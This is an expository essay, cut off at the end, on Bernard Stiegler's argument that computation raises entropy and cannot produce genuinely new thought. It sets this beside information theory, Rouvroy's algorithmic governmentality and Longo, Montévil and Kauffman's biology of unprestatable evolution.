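# Stiegler's Claim That Computation Is Entropic and New Thought Is Incalculable

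## Stiegler, entropy and the terms of the argument

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology who argued, in roughly the last six years of his life, that computation raises entropy. He meant that when a society lets algorithms make more and more of its decisions, people lose knowledge, and places and ways of living become more alike. He also held that calculation cannot produce thinking that opens a new course. "Entropy" has one exact meaning in physics and another in information theory. Stiegler drew on both but used the word more broadly than physicists or engineers do.

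Stiegler came to philosophy late. He dropped out of school, belonged to the French Communist Party until 1976 and ran a jazz bar, among other jobs. He then served five years in prison for armed robbery and studied philosophy there by correspondence. He took his doctorate under Jacques Derrida in 1993. He later directed IRCAM, the Paris institute for research in music and acoustics, and founded an institute for research and innovation at the Centre Pompidou in 2006.

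Daniel Ross, Stiegler's English translator, divides Stiegler's work into three phases in the introduction to *The Neganthropocene* (2018). In the first, which begins in print with *Technics and Time* (1994), Stiegler treats tools as a third kind of memory, alongside genes and the nervous system. In the second, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he turned to political economy and to what he called proletarianization, in which people lose a skill when it passes into a machine and never take it back, as weavers lost theirs to the mechanical loom. Ross ties the third phase to the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity dominates the planet, and dates its new vocabulary from 2014.

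From then on, entropy appears throughout Stiegler's books. *La société automatique* came out in 2015 and in English, as *Automatic Society*, a year later. In a lecture at Durham University in January 2015, Stiegler (2015) renamed the Anthropocene the "Entropocene". Two volumes of *Qu'appelle-t-on panser?* followed in 2018 and 2020. The title puns on *penser*, to think, and *panser*, to dress a wound. His last large project was a collective book, which he edited with a group of scientists, lawyers, artists and philosophers. It appeared in French in 2020 and in English as *Bifurcate* (Stiegler, 2021).

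### Entropy in physics and in information theory

Rudolf Clausius coined the word in the nineteenth century, when engineers wanted to know why a steam engine never turns all its heat into work. Ludwig Boltzmann later gave the idea a statistical form:

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a tiny constant that converts the count into physical units.

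For example, suppose ten coins lie on a table, each heads or tails, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. An observer across the room can make out only how many heads there are. Exactly one arrangement gives ten heads, so W = 1 and, since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero. Ten arrangements give nine heads, and 252 give five heads; ln 252 is about 5.5.

If all ten coins start as heads and one coin, picked at random, is tossed again every second, the number of heads falls and then hovers around five. Far more arrangements have about five heads than have nearly all heads or nearly all tails, and random tosses make every arrangement equally likely in the long run, so no force is needed to produce this drift. The second law of thermodynamics generalises this by stating that entropy does not fall in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Ten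 coins would still all show heads about once in a thousand looks, but for a hundred coins the odds are about one in 10³⁰. A cup of tea holds nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so the odds of a comparable exception there are far smaller still.

The biologist Maël Montévil, Stiegler and three co-authors use entropy in *Bifurcate* to explain how metals can run out although their atoms never disappear. A mine is worth digging because geological processes have concentrated the ore, and such a concentration is highly improbable. Using the metal scatters its atoms again. Likewise, what people call consuming energy is dispersing it as heat.

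Claude Shannon, an American engineer who worked on the transmission of messages, needed a measure of something else: how uncertain a receiver is, on average, about what a source will send next. He arrived at

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The formula multiplies the probability p of each possible message by log₂ p, adds up the results and reverses the sign. For a fair coin, both probabilities are ½ and log₂ ½ is −1, so H = ½ + ½ = 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads gives 1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because nobody learns anything from watching it. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits.

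The two formulas are closely related. If all W outcomes are equally likely, Shannon's sum reduces to log₂ W, which is Boltzmann's expression without the constant and with a different base for the logarithm. Ten fair coin tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes and therefore carry 10 bits. According to a story that Ross repeats in *The Neganthropocene*, the mathematician John von Neumann told Shannon to borrow the name partly because nobody knows what entropy really is, so he would always have the advantage in a debate. Anne Alombert and Michał Krzykawski give a better reason for the likeness in their lexicon at the back of *Bifurcate*, which is that people in both fields start by dividing the system into small states that can be counted or weighted. Whether the term can also be applied to culture is disputed.

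### Negative entropy

Living things seem at first to violate the second law, because a body keeps its molecules in very particular arrangements for decades instead of quickly becoming disordered. Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, addressed this puzzle in *What Is Life?*, lectures he published in 1944. Physicists were used to explaining how order comes from disorder, as when water freezes into crystals, but he thought the problem in biology was how order comes from existing order. He proposed that an organism holds off decay by drawing "negative entropy" from its surroundings, a phrase the physicist Léon Brillouin shortened to "negentropy".

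Organisms don't violate the second law, because it limits isolated systems and organisms are open ones. A refrigerator similarly lowers the entropy of its interior by cooling it, but the coils at the back warm the room and raise the entropy there by more. An animal eats highly structured molecules and gives off heat and waste, and an adult human at rest warms the air about as much as an old 100-watt bulb. The total entropy of the body and its surroundings therefore rises. For the planet as a whole, sunlight makes this possible. For every photon of sunlight it absorbs, the Earth sends roughly twenty infrared photons back into space. These carry off the same energy in a far more scattered form, and plants depend on this difference to live.

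Negentropy is thus always local and temporary, and Stiegler relies on both properties. Alombert and Krzykawski quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who called organisms "local and temporary islands of decreasing entropy". Low entropy alone does not make something alive, since freezing also lowers entropy. Montévil, with Francis Bailly and Giuseppe Longo, prefers a separate term, anti-entropy, for biological organisation.

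### Stiegler's vocabulary

Stiegler's contribution begins with tools. In 1945 Alfred Lotka, a mathematician who worked on biology, observed that humans had taken a new evolutionary path by making organs outside their bodies. This process is called exosomatization, from the Greek for "outside" and "body". Samuele Sartori's *Exteriorization* (2025) gives the everyday examples of a written note, which takes over some of the work of memory, and a camera, which takes over some of the work of sight. Stiegler found the idea in the work of the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, whose use of Lotka he had examined in a 2015 seminar, according to the announcement of a later seminar, pharmakon.fr's *Exorganologie I* (2018). In *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* (2020), Stiegler treats exosomatization as another name for technics and says that it continues life "by means other than life". It also makes humans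 need schools, customs and laws more than any other animal does, because children learn to use their hands as they grow but have to be taught to write.

Some of these organs hold memory, and Stiegler calls them tertiary retention. The first two kinds of retention come from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Primary retention is holding on to the note just past while listening to a tune, without which the listener would hear only separate sounds. Secondary retention is remembering the tune the next day. Stiegler's third kind is the recording or the printed score, which outlasts the listener. He thinks this kind is important because perception is selective, and earlier memories supply the criteria for selecting. Many of those memories come from recordings, books and screens, which also shape what people expect to come next. Whoever controls these artefacts therefore gains some control over attention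 and desire, which is why he takes advertising and social networks so seriously. The category is broad enough to include the works of dead artists, which Stiegler counts among tertiary retentions in a talk quoted by Ryan Bishop, a scholar of art and politics (Bishop (2022), in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*).

Stiegler considers every such organ a pharmakon. According to the *Vocabulary* of Ars Industrialis, the association he co-founded in 2005, the Greek word meant poison, cure and scapegoat at once. The classic example is Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing, which helps people remember, also lets them stop remembering. A modern example is satellite navigation, which gets a driver across a strange city but, with daily use, can leave her unable to cross her own without it. In the Durham lecture, Stiegler wanted automatic systems to be used to support people's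 capacity to break with automatic behaviour. He did not conclude that anyone should give up writing or computers.

That capacity belongs to noesis, which means thinking in the full sense. Stiegler took from Aristotle the idea that a noetic soul is only intermittently noetic and can always fall back into habit. Montévil, Stiegler and their co-authors count craft, sport and art as noetic, so the term isn't reserved for intellectuals. Their plainest example is raising a child. On this view, a parent is thinking while working out what this particular child needs, but not while merely applying a routine.

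Stiegler's terms "anthropy" and "neganthropy" apply entropy and negentropy to human life. In French, *anthropie* and *entropie* sound almost the same, and Stiegler intends the pun. Anthropy is the disorder that human activity produces, including burnt fuel, lost species and high streets whose shops have become the same as every other town's (though by Shannon's measure such sameness has low entropy). Neganthropy counters this disorder through the knowledge that people practise and hand on, and the institutions that sustain it. A choir that teaches newcomers the local songs and occasionally writes a new one would be a small example. Neganthropy can also decay, once knowledge becomes dogma.

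Stiegler called the study of this double power neganthropology, and he developed it in opposition to the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. At the end of *Tristes Tropiques* (1955), Lévi-Strauss wrote that human beings have done little except break down structures, and that anthropology might better be spelled "entropology". In the Durham lecture, Stiegler replied that plants and animals also break down structures, and that all life is a detour on the way back to disorder, which technical life makes more extreme in both directions. He thought that calling this detour nothing because it ends meant throwing away the only thing worth caring about.

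Stiegler saw that his position left it unclear how anyone would measure negentropy in a society. In the same lecture, he said that whatever is entropic from one angle is negentropic from another. A supermarket chain's logistics are highly ordered, for example, but the same system may empty a market square. Boltzmann's S is measured in joules per kelvin and Shannon's H in bits. For economic life, by contrast, *Bifurcate* proposes indicators that the people of a locality would settle by debate. That may be sensible politics, but it leaves neganthropy much less precisely defined than the two quantities it resembles.

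Bifurcation, the last of the borrowed terms, comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where it means a qualitative change in behaviour as some condition passes a threshold. A plastic ruler pressed at both ends stays straight up to a certain load, then bows to the left or right. An engineer can calculate the load and both bowed shapes beforehand. Stiegler instead uses the term for departures that do not follow from the existing trend. For example, a town's traffic might grow for thirty years, with every forecast calling for a wider road, until the residents decide to close the centre to cars. Extending the traffic counts would never have produced that decision. The foreword to *Bifurcate* places the incalculable at the origin of every such bifurcation, for good or ill.

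Stiegler died in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the general public. He mostly attacked the computing behind recommendation systems, targeted advertising, automated trading and "big data", though he spoke of deep learning in his 2019 Nanjing lectures. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece in a text. Training on a vast body of writing adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. To write, the model draws one piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train it further on feedback so that the results are useful as answers.

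In Stiegler's terms, such a model is an exosomatic organ built from tertiary retentions. It runs on the kind of probabilities that go into Shannon's formula, so it is a natural test of his argument. He claimed that no calculation from recorded data, however powerful, can produce the thinking that opens a new course, and that a society which relies on such calculation instead of thinking will lose its knowledge and its diversity.

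## Stiegler's case that new thought exceeds calculation

Stiegler summarised his argument in a lecture on artificial intelligence in Shanghai on 23 November 2018. Stiegler (2018) began from the postulate that "all noetic intelligence is artificial". He put cave painting, writing, telescopes, calculating machines and present-day AI in one series of artefacts that people think with, and held that thinking changes as these artefacts change. He was therefore asking whether people who think with a given artefact go on gaining knowledge or hand their knowledge over and lose it, rather than defending a natural human mind against an artificial machine.

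Other living things have what Stiegler called natural intelligence. On his account, an animal can fail, which ultimately means dying, but it cannot be stupid. Stupidity becomes possible only with artefacts, which can work exactly as intended and still do harm. In one of his examples, software at IRCAM produced only perfectly correct notes for the Queen of the Night's aria in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, and the result was unbearable to listen to. He did not object to machines that outdo people, since there would be no point in building a car, or a bow and arrow, that was slower than a human being.

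### The argument in six steps

Stiegler never numbered his steps. The order below and the sentence that opens each step are reconstructions. The rest of each entry shows where he makes the point.

1. Artefacts can raise entropy or defer it. Stiegler says so in Shanghai, where he calls them pharmaka. Stiegler, in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, adds that no biological law settles how people should arrange them.
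2. People defer entropy through knowledge, which lets them depart from the trend. In Shanghai he says that knowledge alone can generate "positive bifurcations". In the *Neganthropology* essay he describes a society that is closing in on itself and needs a change it cannot calculate, and he looks for that change in knowledge of how to live, do and think.
3. Algorithms automate what Kant called the understanding, but not reason. The Shanghai lecture has the short formula that algorithms are a "hypertrophy of the understanding".
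4. Algorithms work on records of what people have done, and platforms use the results to steer what people do next. The essay describes the loop: people produce personal data, networks process the data almost instantly, and the output acts back on their expectations and behaviour.
5. Nobody can derive a departure from those records. In Shanghai he says that "anti-anthropic bifurcation is what exceeds all calculation", that is, bifurcation that works against anthropy. In the essay he says that recorded traces open up possibilities but cannot choose between them.
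6. When calculation spreads to everything, it therefore destroys the local diversity from which departures come. The Shanghai lecture ends on this point, and the locality under threat there is the whole biosphere.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, the claim that records cannot yield a departure, and Stiegler gives it little support in the lecture. He remarks that no thought that really thinks resembles any other, then states that bifurcation exceeds calculation. For his reasons, we have to look elsewhere in his work, chiefly to his reading of Immanuel Kant and to two Belgian theorists of data.

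### Understanding and reason

In Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), the understanding brings experience under concepts and rules, while reason looks for the principles that hold those rules together. Stiegler simplifies this into a contrast between analysis, which follows rules, and synthesis, which decides. He explained this contrast in October 2014 at a Paris seminar with the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, published as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler 2016). He said Kant would have accepted that a machine could do the work of the understanding. Leibniz had already designed a calculating machine, and big data extends the same idea. Reason takes what the understanding has sorted and decides in light of ends. Stiegler compared reason roughly to the will, but conceded that the matter was not so simple.

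Rouvroy described software that advises judges on early release by comparing prisoners with the profiles of typical reoffenders. This comparison is an act of the understanding, but the judge still has to decide what justice requires in the case. For Stiegler, the law that guides her is a promise about how people want to live, and no description of how they actually live can replace it. Rouvroy pointed out that a judge who goes against the software takes personal responsibility for any later offence. Judges may therefore stop deciding even though they still have the power to.

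Stiegler's other case was the financial crisis of 2008. That June, Chris Anderson had argued in the magazine *Wired* that scientists with enough data no longer needed theories, because correlations were enough. Four months later Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, admitted to Congress that he had been wrong to trust the automated models of finance, which used only about twenty years of data. Stiegler concluded that the bankers had "gained in understanding" and lost in reasoning. He calls this hypertrophy, the growth of one faculty until it crowds out another. The case shows that people had stopped criticising their models, but not that calculation had reached a limit, since a model fitted to a longer period that included crashes would probably have given more warning.

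In the *Critique*, Kant assigns synthesis, the combining of what the senses deliver, to the understanding as well, so he does not draw the line between analysis and synthesis where Stiegler does. Another passage would support Stiegler better. Kant argues there that no rule can fully specify when to apply a rule, because that would take a further rule, and so on without end. He concludes that judgement is a talent that people practise. But he adds that they sharpen it on examples, and present-day AI systems also learn mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

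Stiegler gives his most explicit reason in the *Neganthropology* essay. Knowledge grows, he says, when someone interprets what others have recorded and invents a new category, which peers then examine and accept. Machines can do part of the examining, such as checking every line of a mathematical proof. But accepting an interpretation that changes the categories "can never be delegated to systems", because accepting it is itself interpretation. As stated, this is close to true by definition. Stiegler has just said that to choose means to "disautomatize", or break with an automatism, and if choosing means that, no automaton can choose, whatever its output looks like.

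His talk of new criteria suggests a less circular version of the claim. In the example of the town that closed its centre to cars, a traffic model can search for the road layout that gives the shortest journeys, and it may find one that no engineer had thought of. But the residents decided that short journeys were no longer what they wanted most, and this changed the standard for judging a layout. On this reading, which is a reconstruction, calculation finds the best answer by a given standard and reason revises the standard. This version is more substantive than the definition, but it leaves open whether a machine could revise its own standards.

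### Algorithmic governmentality

Stiegler took much of his account of how data steer people from Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns, who called the process algorithmic governmentality. They adapted the term from Michel Foucault, who used "governmentality" for the many ways of governing conduct, of which law is only one. *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) begins with a change in statistics. Nineteenth-century statisticians described a population through its "average man" and measured individuals by their distance from him. Data miners can look for patterns directly in the data, without any such norm.

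At the seminar, Rouvroy described how this works. Companies and public bodies first collect traces such as clicks, locations and purchases, and strip them of their context, so that each becomes a signal that means nothing to the person who left it. Analysts then run algorithms over many people's traces to find correlations, without asking about causes. The resulting profiles combine fragments of many lives and describe nobody in particular. Finally, someone uses the profiles to change the surroundings of anyone who fits them, with an alert, a price, a recommended book or a refusal.

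She called this last move pre-emption and distinguished it from older ways of governing. A law forbids an act, but people can still commit it and then argue their case in court. Prevention acts on the causes of an act. Pre-emption arranges people's surroundings so that the act cannot happen, or so that it happens before anyone has chosen it. She noted that Amazon had patented a way to send out goods before customers had completed their orders. She also imagined insurers searching online forums for victims of domestic violence and raising their premiums or refusing them cover. By the insurer's calculations this would be fair, since each customer would pay for her own risk, but the insurer would be treating a woman who might have escaped as already almost dead.

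In her view, people lose the possibility of not doing what they are likely to do. Rouvroy (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and the End(s) of Critique*, adds that people become individuals through relations with what is different from them, and that personalisation keeps stifling this difference. Stiegler called the traces "digital pheromones", after the chemical trails ants use to guide one another, and recalled Norbert Wiener's worry in 1948 that cybernetics might lead to a "fascist ant-state".

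Rouvroy also supplied a better reason than Stiegler's for thinking that data cannot contain a departure. Records hold only what happened. The many plans that people dropped and utopias that nobody built leave few traces outside works of art, though they are among the best materials for imagining something else. But a computer can also calculate without records, for example by playing a game against itself and producing positions that nobody has recorded. Her observation therefore supports a claim about calculation from data, which is narrower than Stiegler's claim about "all calculation".

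Rouvroy's account also complicates Stiegler's idea of lost diversity. In *Noodiversity, technodiversity*, Stiegler (2020) identifies the improbable with diversity and the probable with a tendency to eliminate it. But Rouvroy stresses that data miners need the outliers that older statisticians threw away as noise, so they keep them, and that the number of profiles has no limit. The two views are compatible only if diversity can survive in the data while it shrinks in people's lives, because everyone keeps meeting what their own profile predicts. How much it shrinks would then depend on how strongly profiling steers people, and neither Stiegler nor Rouvroy measured this.

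Stiegler disagreed with Rouvroy on two points. She thought that some things, such as misery and pity, escape digitisation. He answered that anything can be digitised and that the question is whether it can be reduced to calculation. (A library can scan a poem, for example, without settling what it means.) He also thought that algorithmic governmentality would destroy itself. Citing Frédéric Kaplan, he said that the way Google makes money from language gradually reduces the variety of languages until nothing is left to exploit. He saw no sense in banning big data and wanted to build tools that would let people interpret it.

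### A strong claim and a weak one

Stiegler conflates two claims that need separate defences. The strong claim is that no calculation can ever produce a bifurcation, and the weak one is that calculation, as companies and governments now organise it, suppresses the people who could. In his introduction to the second part of Stiegler's 2020 essay, Ross states both in successive sentences, writing that computers "can never truly decide" and yet that it is possible to create a world from which real decision has vanished.

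Either claim could be true without the other. If machines were incapable of new thought but society gave everyone the leisure to think, the strong claim would hold and the weak one would fail. The reverse would be true if machines opened new directions in science while feeds and targeted advertising wore out people's attention.

Much of Stiegler's evidence bears on the weak claim. He emphasizes speed. Digital signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, roughly four million times as fast as nerve impulses, so an automated system can act on people's expectations before they have time to deliberate. He also mentions the stock market crash of October 1987, in which automated trading programs reinforced one another's selling. Market authorities concluded afterwards that the programs should differ more from one another. Their conclusion supports his view that uniformity makes a system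 fragile, but the crash doesn't support the strong claim, because the remedy was more varied calculation.

In Shanghai he conceded that it would be "entirely possible" to use the analytical power of algorithms to defer entropy, but engineers would have to change the data structures so that algorithms helped people deliberate. He gave no worked example in the lecture, but a video service that stores how long each person watches, and uses this to choose the next clip, could instead store viewers' comments on particular passages and present conflicting readings to a group for debate. At the seminar he recalled helping the French national library develop computing tools for interpretation, and in 2020 he called for a new theoretical computer science that would take the need for diversity into account.

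If such a redesign is possible, computation is entropic under what Stiegler called the current criteria of value, but not inherently. Both the weak and the strong claim still hold, the weak one because it concerns how people now organise computing, and the strong one because people would still have to depart from the trend themselves, with the redesigned machines helping them.

### What Stiegler says about scale

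The statement that noetic intelligence cannot be scaled goes further than Stiegler's Shanghai lecture, where he states no law about how much thinking a given amount of computing can yield. He discusses scale there using both meanings of the French *échelle*, "ladder" and "scale". He rejects the picture of intelligence as a ladder with geniuses at the top, a criticism he takes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He then observes that industrial capitalism depends on economies of scale, and that platforms depend on techniques for handling data at every size, from medical devices inside the body to systems that span the planet. He worries about what happens to a particular place, with its own pace of discussion, when a system that large absorbs it.

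Such a law requires the strong claim. If only the weak claim is true, organising the same computers better might produce much more thought. Even the strong claim is not quite enough, because people might use machines to make more departures of their own, as astronomers did with the telescope. More computing would then bring more new thought, even though every new thought still came from a person.

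To rule this out, one would have to add that new thought is scarce because we lack something computing cannot supply. Stiegler comes close to this claim when he objects that Kelly's many kinds of cognition are only functions, whereas faculties are "social, and not just psychic". On that view, a thousand copies of a program multiply a function but do not make a scientific community, whose members bring different memories to the same problem and argue over it. But his concession about data structures allows that computing could help such communities form and argue. His texts therefore support the modest conclusion that more computing does not by itself bring more new thought.

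### Ross on ChatGPT

In a memorial lecture on 5 August 2023, the third anniversary of Stiegler's death, Ross applied Stiegler's ideas to ChatGPT. *Too Soon / Too Late* (Ross, 2023) first sets out three responses by other philosophers. Catherine Malabou, who used to think that only brains were plastic, now sees "a creative dimension" in machine learning and cites new kinds of moves in go. Anne Alombert and Giuseppe Longo deny that such machines learn or invent. Yuk Hui thinks the systems have crossed a threshold because they use their results to improve how they decide.

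Ross's position is closest to that of Alombert and Longo, but he argues from an early idea of Stiegler's, the idiotext. An idiotext is a memory that someone rewrites while reading it. When a person plays the same record twice, she experiences it differently the second time because the first hearing has changed her, and she now selects different things. Something she had long stopped noticing may seem full of meaning. Stiegler called this return "recurrence", and Ross contrasts it with recursion, in which a computer applies an operation to that operation's own results.

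ChatGPT also gives two different answers to the same request. Ross, following Alombert and Longo, explains that this happens because the programmers included a randomiser, without which the same input would always produce the same output. The listener needs no randomiser, because her listening is "an active going to meet" what she hears.

This comparison is weaker than it seems. The listener has changed between the two hearings, so a fair test would let the machine's situation change too. It does change within a single conversation, because the model receives its first answer as part of the second input and can respond differently without any randomness. But this change seldom lasts. In ordinary use the model's weights stay fixed, while the listener keeps the effects of her first hearing.

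Ross's point about aims is stronger. He says that people do not receive their aims ready-made, and that encountering another person or a book can change what they are trying to do. A computer, by contrast, takes in data in a form its makers fixed beforehand, for purposes they chose. This applies the earlier argument about revising the standard to computers. Ross limits his claim to any "currently conceivable AI" and hedges with "as far as I can see", so he claims less than Stiegler does with "never".

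### The charge of dogmatism

Stiegler's critics object to that "never", and to his tone more generally. Several of them contributed to the essay collection that Gerald Moore introduces in *Crediting Stiegler*. David-François Sebbah finds an "almost oracular tone" and an increasingly prophetic certainty in the later books. Jean-Hugues Barthélémy says that from about 2010 Stiegler coined words, such as "neganthropy", without developing them into concepts, and referred readers to other books for explanations that were equally thin or never appeared. Moore finds it ironic that Stiegler accused computational systems of "blind certainty" while seeming just as certain himself.

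Moore's own answer is partly psychological. Stiegler often cited Gregory Bateson's account of the alcoholic, who cannot give up drinking because it has become part of who he is. Moore suggests that exhausted people cling to certainties in a similar way, and that this may have happened to Stiegler. He adds that Stiegler's theory already contains the remedy, because if thinking is intermittent, then truth is too. An insight belongs to a particular time and place, and it becomes dogma once it no longer helps anyone change course. Readers who take this seriously would have to give up some of Stiegler's certainties to keep his ideas useful.

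The suggestion about exhaustion may explain the tone, but it cannot supply a missing argument. A better reply is that the charge applies to some of his claims more than others. The weak claim is about what present systems do to people, and anyone can look for evidence for or against it, however solemnly Stiegler announced it. He also left room for correcting it, as the remark about data structures shows. The critics are right about the strong claim. He asserts it of all calculation, but his reasons either build the conclusion into the word "choose" or apply only to calculation from records.

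Moore raises another difficulty about amateurs, in whom Stiegler placed great hope. Amateurs who do their own research may break with a stale consensus, but people who believe the Earth is flat also do their own research and reject the consensus. Stiegler's answer was that citizens should consult experts, but Moore observes that they are not always willing or able to do so.

Stiegler tried out his ideas in Plaine Commune, a group of suburbs north of Paris where residents worked with researchers on local problems. According to Moore, he privately called the experiments a failure and blamed poor funding, impatient politicians and a lack of suitable projects. The best known is a clinic for families whose small children spend too much time in front of screens. The people involved came to see how often parents handed over a tablet because they were exhausted. One of the clinic's more notable achievements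 was a local babysitting network.

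## The version from theoretical biology

Stiegler gave little reason to think that recorded data cannot yield a new course. Some of the scientists he worked with had a more precise argument about evolution. Giuseppe Longo, a mathematician, and Maël Montévil hold that nobody can list beforehand everything that living things might become, and that therefore no law determines what they will become. In *The “question concerning technology” and the ordeal of truth*, an essay for Biennale Warszawa, Stiegler made the relation between entropy, negentropy and what Longo and Montévil call anti-entropy part of his own question. But Stiegler (2018) used their term loosely, treating anti-entropy and Schrödinger's negative entropy as two names for negentropy, whereas Longo and Montévil distinguish them.

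### Anti-entropy

Longo and the physicist Francis Bailly set out the idea of anti-entropy in a 2009 paper. Montévil, Stiegler, Longo and the biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein explain it in their chapter of *Bifurcate*. They use the term to mean the organisation of living things, which consists of their organs and functions. An organism maintains its anti-entropy by renewing its parts, as skin does when a cut heals. Living things produce anti-entropy when their organisation gains something new, as when the forelimbs of some dinosaurs first carried them through the air.

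Low entropy differs from biological organisation. A gram of water gives off about 334 joules as it freezes at 273 kelvin, so its entropy falls by about 1.2 joules per kelvin. Freezing a mouse also lowers its entropy, but ice crystals tear its cells apart and kill it. The co-authors make the same point about the whole planet. A major glaciation would lower the Earth's entropy, because the heat would escape into space, but it would also destroy life. Such a glaciation would be desirable if the only aim were to minimise entropy.

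Organisms also depend on processes that raise entropy. A cell often makes a compound in one place and needs it in another. The molecules spread through the cell by random motion until some of them get there. This spreading increases entropy, and without it the cell would stop working.

A heart on a laboratory bench has no function, because pumping matters only to an animal that needs its blood moved. Anti-entropy is therefore relative to a particular organism with a particular history, and nobody could determine it from the arrangement of the heart's molecules alone. For similar reasons, the co-authors do not think that information theory, which deals with strings of symbols, can capture it. A drawback is that their chapter gives anti-entropy no unit, so they can say that anti-entropy is lost when a species dies out, but not how much.

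Montévil, Stiegler and their co-authors base their argument about calculation on how new functions arise. They say biologists can predict neither when a new function will appear nor what kind of thing it will be. A gambler doesn't know how a die will fall, but she knows that it has six faces and can give each a probability. If she didn't know what the faces were, she would have nothing to assign probabilities to. They conclude that probability theory is not enough to describe evolution.

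### How physics fixes what is possible

Longo and Montévil worked out this conclusion with Stuart Kauffman, an American theoretical biologist, in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012). The paper begins with how physicists describe a system. Before calculating anything, a physicist chooses the quantities that matter and so defines a phase space, the set of all states the system could be in.

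Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, gives the example of seven balls on a billiard table. Each ball needs two numbers for its position and two for its momentum (mass times velocity), so 28 numbers describe the whole table at any moment. The cushions limit the positions. Every situation that can arise in the game is a point in a 28-dimensional space, which the physicist knows before the game starts. Given the starting values, she uses Newton's laws to deduce the path of every ball. Kauffman says that the laws "entail" the paths, as premises entail a conclusion.

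Many systems that nobody can predict still fit this scheme. Henri Poincaré found in the 1890s that when three bodies attract one another, a tiny error in the starting values can grow until a forecast is worthless. But the laws still determine the paths, and the space stays the same. Quantum mechanics may leave the result of a single measurement open, but a physicist can list the possible results and calculate their probabilities. Adding dimensions causes no difficulty in itself. When another gas molecule drifts into a box, the description needs six more numbers, but the physicist already knew what kind they would be.

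A space can also be defined even if it is very large. Twenty kinds of amino acid can form about 10²⁶⁰ different proteins that are 200 units long. Longo and colleagues point out that the universe could not have made each of them once, even if all its particles had done nothing else, so which complex molecules exist depends on history. But they add that glass also never passes through all its possible arrangements, and physicists describe it well in a fixed space. To show that evolution is different, they need a space that changes in ways nobody could have stated beforehand. They call such a space unprestatable.

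### How evolution changes what is possible

According to Longo and colleagues, the quantities that matter in evolution are the features that natural selection acts on, such as organs and what they do. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping keeps the animal alive, and the noise it makes is a side effect. In different surroundings, a side effect can become what keeps an animal alive, and biologists find out only afterwards.

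Kauffman compares the parts of an organism to a screwdriver. People can use a screwdriver to open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or spear fish by tying it to a stick, and they can rent out the spear for five per cent of the catch. He sees no end to the list of uses, and no natural order to them as there is for whole numbers. He infers that no algorithm could list them all. If the same is true of every molecule and organ, nobody can state in advance all the possibilities open to evolution.

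Without the space, biologists cannot write equations of motion for evolution. Even if they had such equations, solving them would require knowing each organism's niche, meaning the surroundings and way of life that decide whether it survives. The niche corresponds to the cushions of the billiard table, but it takes shape together with the organism. Longo and colleagues conclude that no law entails the course of evolution.

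Their main example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that lets many fish hover. They trace it to the lungs of early fish. Water got into some of these lungs, leaving a sac that held both air and water. Suppose a fish weighs 105 grams and its flesh takes up 100 cubic centimetres. It is denser than fresh water and sinks. If the sac contains 5 cubic centimetres of air, the fish takes up 105 cubic centimetres, weighs as much as the water it displaces, and can stay at one depth without swimming.

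All this is ordinary physics, and Longo and colleagues accept physical explanations of an organ that already exists. But they deny that anyone studying the first lungs could have listed buoyancy control, and every other function a lung might take on, as variables in a theory of what would come next. They argue that we likewise could not name every new function that existing human parts might take on in the next three million years, and that we would not know when our list was complete.

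Once fish had swim bladders, a worm could evolve to live only in them, and one parasite, *Anguillicola crassus*, does live in those of eels. Natural selection favoured the bladder because it helped fish to float, and no fish gained anything from housing worms. Longo and colleagues therefore say that the bladder enabled the worm's way of life but did not cause it. In their view, evolution keeps creating its own future possibilities in this way.

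### Two objections to the biological argument

Kauffman's step from "no natural order" to "no algorithm" does not hold as it stands, because anything people can describe in writing can be put in an artificial order. A program could print every string of letters, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and it would eventually print a description of every use of a screwdriver that anyone could write down. The difficulty lies in recognising the uses rather than listing them, because the program would also print an enormous amount of nonsense and would not mark which strings describe something that works.

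A physicist might also object that the fish, the water and the worm all consist of particles, and that the space of positions and momenta was the same before and after the swim bladder appeared. Longo and colleagues reply that nobody can define potential uses in the language of physics. A complete record of the particles' movements would contain no description of lungs or floating. They also hold that some mutations start with quantum events that have no determinate cause, so the starting values would not have fixed a single path. Their reply is a reasonable defence of biology as a separate science, but it concerns what scientists can deduce in terms of organs and functions. Longo and colleagues call the lack of a definite list and order "epistemic", meaning a matter of knowledge.

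Kauffman concludes that no observer can calculate what evolution will produce. This differs from Stiegler's strong claim that no calculating system can produce a real departure. A fish's lung and the water inside it understand nothing, yet together they gave rise to a new function. A computer that follows fixed rules might likewise take part in a history that nobody could have deduced. Kauffman extends his conclusion to the economy, law and culture, all of which now contain computers.

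### Rewriting systems and Galileo

Montévil, Stiegler and their co-authors define computers as "automatic rewriting systems". A rewriting system replaces one string of symbols with another according to rules. To add three and two, for example, it can start with three strokes, a plus sign and two strokes, and apply the rule "delete the plus sign". Five strokes remain, and the procedure requires no concept of number. A language model does something similar on a vast scale, with rows of numbers instead of strokes.

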